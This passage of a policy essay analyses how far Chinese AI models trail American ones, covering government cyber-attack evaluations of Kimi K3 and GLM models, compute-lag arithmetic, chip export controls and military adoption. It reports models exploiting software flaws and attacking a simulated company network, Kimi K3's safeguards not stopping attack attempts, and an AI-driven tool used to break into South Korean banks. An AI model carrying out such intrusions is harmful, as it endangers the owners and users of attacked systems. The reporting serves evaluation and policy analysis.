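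Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24. Kimi K3's score is more than half the 57 percent that Mythos Preview, an American model, received in CAISI's earlier report on GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 did not complete the final stage for any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so for 20 on average. It would therefore be of very little use to somebody who wants to take over a computer but cannot finish the attack himself.

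The second test was a 32-step attack on the simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two strongest American models finished it in six and seven. The average makes Kimi K3 look weaker than it is, because an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance, 22 attempts give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. A model that succeeds 60 percent of the time needs only three attempts to pass that level. British testers estimated that a full-length run with GLM-5.2 cost $46, so 22 attempts at that price would cost about $1,000. However, the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a real company might notice the failed attempts.

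Woodward and Rogoyski caution that the institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, to measure their full ability. Customers get these models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so a criminal without special access might get more help from it than from a stronger American model whose safeguards block him.

The institutes did not convert the result into a lead in months. They placed Kimi K3 on a chart of overall hacking ability, but with a wide margin of error because they had only its ExploitBench results. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain the shortfall. This is plausible because a model trained on another's outputs can learn the common steps of an attack without the rarer skill needed to finish one, but nobody can tell from test scores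 how Moonshot trained Kimi K3.

Chinese models soon rose above zero. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

### What a lag means

Suppose a model's capability doubles every D months and a rival is L months behind. The rival's capability, as a share of the leader's, is then

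2^(−L/D).

| Doubling time (D) | 4 months behind | 8 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 50% | 25% |
| 7 months | 67% | 45% |
| 12 months | 79% | 63% |

If capability doubles every four months, a rival four months behind, as Epoch estimates, has half the leader's capability, while one eight months behind, as CAISI estimates, has a quarter.

The formula assumes that growth is steady, that the lag stays constant and that "half the capability" is a meaningful quantity. Test scores fit it poorly, because a model that scores 40 percent is not half as capable as one that scores 80. A better fit is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The evaluation group METR estimates the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. In 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster towards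 the end of that period. But depending on the job, a model that handles eight-hour tasks may be much more or much less than half as useful as one that handles 16-hour tasks.

The ratio can also stay the same while the difference grows. If the two models handle tasks of 16 and 8 hours today and both double every four months, they will handle 128 and 64 hours in a year.

The delay before a rival's model poses a given danger depends on how many months the rival is behind, whatever the doubling time. If the leader's model can first break into a poorly defended hospital network in January and the rival is six months behind, the rival's model can do it in July. The leader will have a much better model by then, but the hospital is no safer unless somebody has used that model to repair the network. A government can therefore keep a comfortable relative lead and still have only six months to prepare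 for each new danger.

### Why the same capability keeps getting cheaper

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) why a lead can last even as the technology behind it spreads. Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper over time because chips provide more computing power per dollar and better training methods need less of it. According to Stanford's AI Index, for instance, the cost of training an image-recognition system to a set accuracy fell from about $1,100 in 2017 to under $5 in 2021.

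When training costs fall, more developers can afford existing capabilities, but the best-funded developers stay ahead by reaching new ones first. Suppose a certain capability costs $90 million to train and the cost falls by two thirds a year. After two years it costs $10 million, and many more companies and governments can afford it. But a developer that still has $90 million can now buy nine times as much effective training, and will probably use it to reach something new. Others will be able to afford that new capability later. Pilz, Heim and Brown concluded that governments should use the interval to find out what the newest models can do and prepare for their spread.

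Epoch's data fit this fairly well. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's index, close to the 150 scored by GPT-5, which came out the previous August. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing power used for GPT-5, although it labels its GPT-5 figure speculative. By April OpenAI had reached 158 with GPT-5.5. The leader's advantage would shrink if extra computing power stopped producing useful improvements. It would also shrink in tasks such as reading licence plates, where a model that is almost always right leaves little room for improvement.

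### The argument over chip controls

If the ability to train the next model depends on computing power, a government can try to keep its lead by restricting chip exports. The United States has done this since October 2022, but people still disagree about whether it works.

Public estimates of American and Chinese computing power are rough. In 2025 Pilz, Heim and two colleagues compiled a list of about 500 AI supercomputers and found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power and China 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. The list covered only a small part of the world total, and Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose their systems. For the largest training runs, Epoch's estimates, also speculative, are 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, which are about three and 25 times the estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ for the largest Chinese runs.

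China's own production of advanced AI chips is small. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. In December, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's 2026 output would provide about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. Smuggling may have mattered about as much as domestic production. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, gave a best guess of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

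These production and smuggling figures date from 2025, and the United States has since loosened some controls and tightened others. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a much better chip than China could then legally buy, to approved Chinese customers. The November 2026 rule restricted rented chips.

Critics say the controls failed, since the gap narrowed anyway. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called them "a failure" in May 2025 and said they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Huang had a commercial interest, because Nvidia was losing sales, but the history of earlier controls gives some support to his claim about Chinese chip development.

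Defenders of the controls answer that the gap would be smaller still if China could buy chips freely. Their strongest evidence comes from Chinese AI developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American companies could devote huge amounts of computing power to research while his team used most of its own to serve customers. Executives may prefer to blame a chip shortage rather than their own decisions, but these companies want the controls lifted, and saying that the controls hurt them gives Washington a reason to keep them.

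Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, also thinks that advanced chips and memory are what hold China back most. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it cannot use the extra power for AI without the chips. The shortage also makes it harder to recruit researchers, who have more computing power to try out new ideas in the United States. In the earlier model of inputs and routes, chips are the slowest input.

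The timing of the narrowing in 2024 weakens the critics' case. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023, and DeepSeek used those chips to train V3, the model that caused so much alarm. Because chips stay useful for years, Chinese companies could still work in 2024 with hardware not far behind that of American companies. The narrowing is therefore weak evidence of how stricter controls would affect the lead over a longer period.

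A rough calculation gives an idea of the time at stake. Suppose that capability depends only on effective training compute, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, and that this grows by a factor of G a year at the frontier. A rival with the same methods and 1/R of the computing power is then

12 × ln R / ln G months

behind. Epoch has estimated that leading developers increase their computing power four- to fivefold a year and that methods improve about threefold, so take G = 12. A rival with a tenth of the computing power would be about 11 months behind, and one with a fifth about 8. If the controls are the reason that R is ten and not five, they have added about three months.

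The measured lags are mostly shorter than 11 months, so either the ratio is lower than ten or Chinese companies make up part of the difference through better methods, distillation or concentrating their chips on a few models. China does better than expected from its chips alone, and would probably do better still with more of them. But the controls seem to add only months to the lead, because AI is progressing so fast that even a large advantage in chips gives a short lead.

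The measured gaps between models also leave out how many copies each side can run. If two countries have equally good models but one has ten times as many chips, that country can run ten times as many copies to search for software flaws or analyse satellite images. Chip controls may have a more lasting effect on the number of copies than on the lag between models.

### What a few months are worth to armed forces

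Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. For armed forces, the answer depends heavily on how fast they can put a new model to use.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that inventing a technology first often matters less than being able to adopt it. His adoption-capacity theory holds that adoption depends on how much an innovation costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Britain's navy pioneered the aircraft carrier during the First World War, but by 1941 the American and Japanese navies had learned to use carriers in large groups and had overtaken it. AI software costs little to copy once trained, so on this theory reorganising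 is usually the harder part. A staff that plans operations with AI needs new training, new procedures and a decision about who is responsible for mistakes.

Jeffrey Ding reached a similar conclusion about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argued that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, by spreading it through many industries, which takes decades and a large supply of ordinary engineers. American factories still got only about half their power from electric motors in 1920, almost 40 years after the first commercial power stations. On Ding's account, a few months' lead at the frontier matters much less than how widely each country uses the technology it has.

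A military lead depends on how quickly each side adopts a model as well as on who develops it first. If the leader has a laboratory lead of L months, and its forces need A months to adopt a model while the rival's need B, the leader fields the capability L + B − A months before the rival. With a six-month laboratory lead, a leader that needs 24 months to adopt the model fields it six months after a rival that needs 12. If the leader needs 12 months and the rival 24, the leader fields it 18 months earlier. In both cases, the 12-month difference in adoption time affects the result more than the six-month laboratory lead.

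The American military can adopt software much faster than weapons. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that major weapons programmes were expected to take almost 12 years to deliver a first capability. By contrast, the Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to analyse drone video with AI, and had its first programs in use in the Middle East by the end of that year, though wider use took years. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to aim to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. If it does, a six-month lead becomes usable, at least for office work and intelligence analysis. A missile with a new model built into it will still take years to test. China's military is also seeking to use AI, and Reuters found a dozen of its procurement notices in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek.

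Hacking is the main exception to the slow pace, because an intelligence agency can use a better model almost as soon as it arrives. Defenders can also use the time to find and repair flaws, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. But computers remain vulnerable until they receive the repair, and GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox worked during that interval. The House committees also report that in late September and early October an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The committees rely on press accounts, and older tools might also have been enough to break into the banks. If the accounts are right, the attacker did not need a frontier model.
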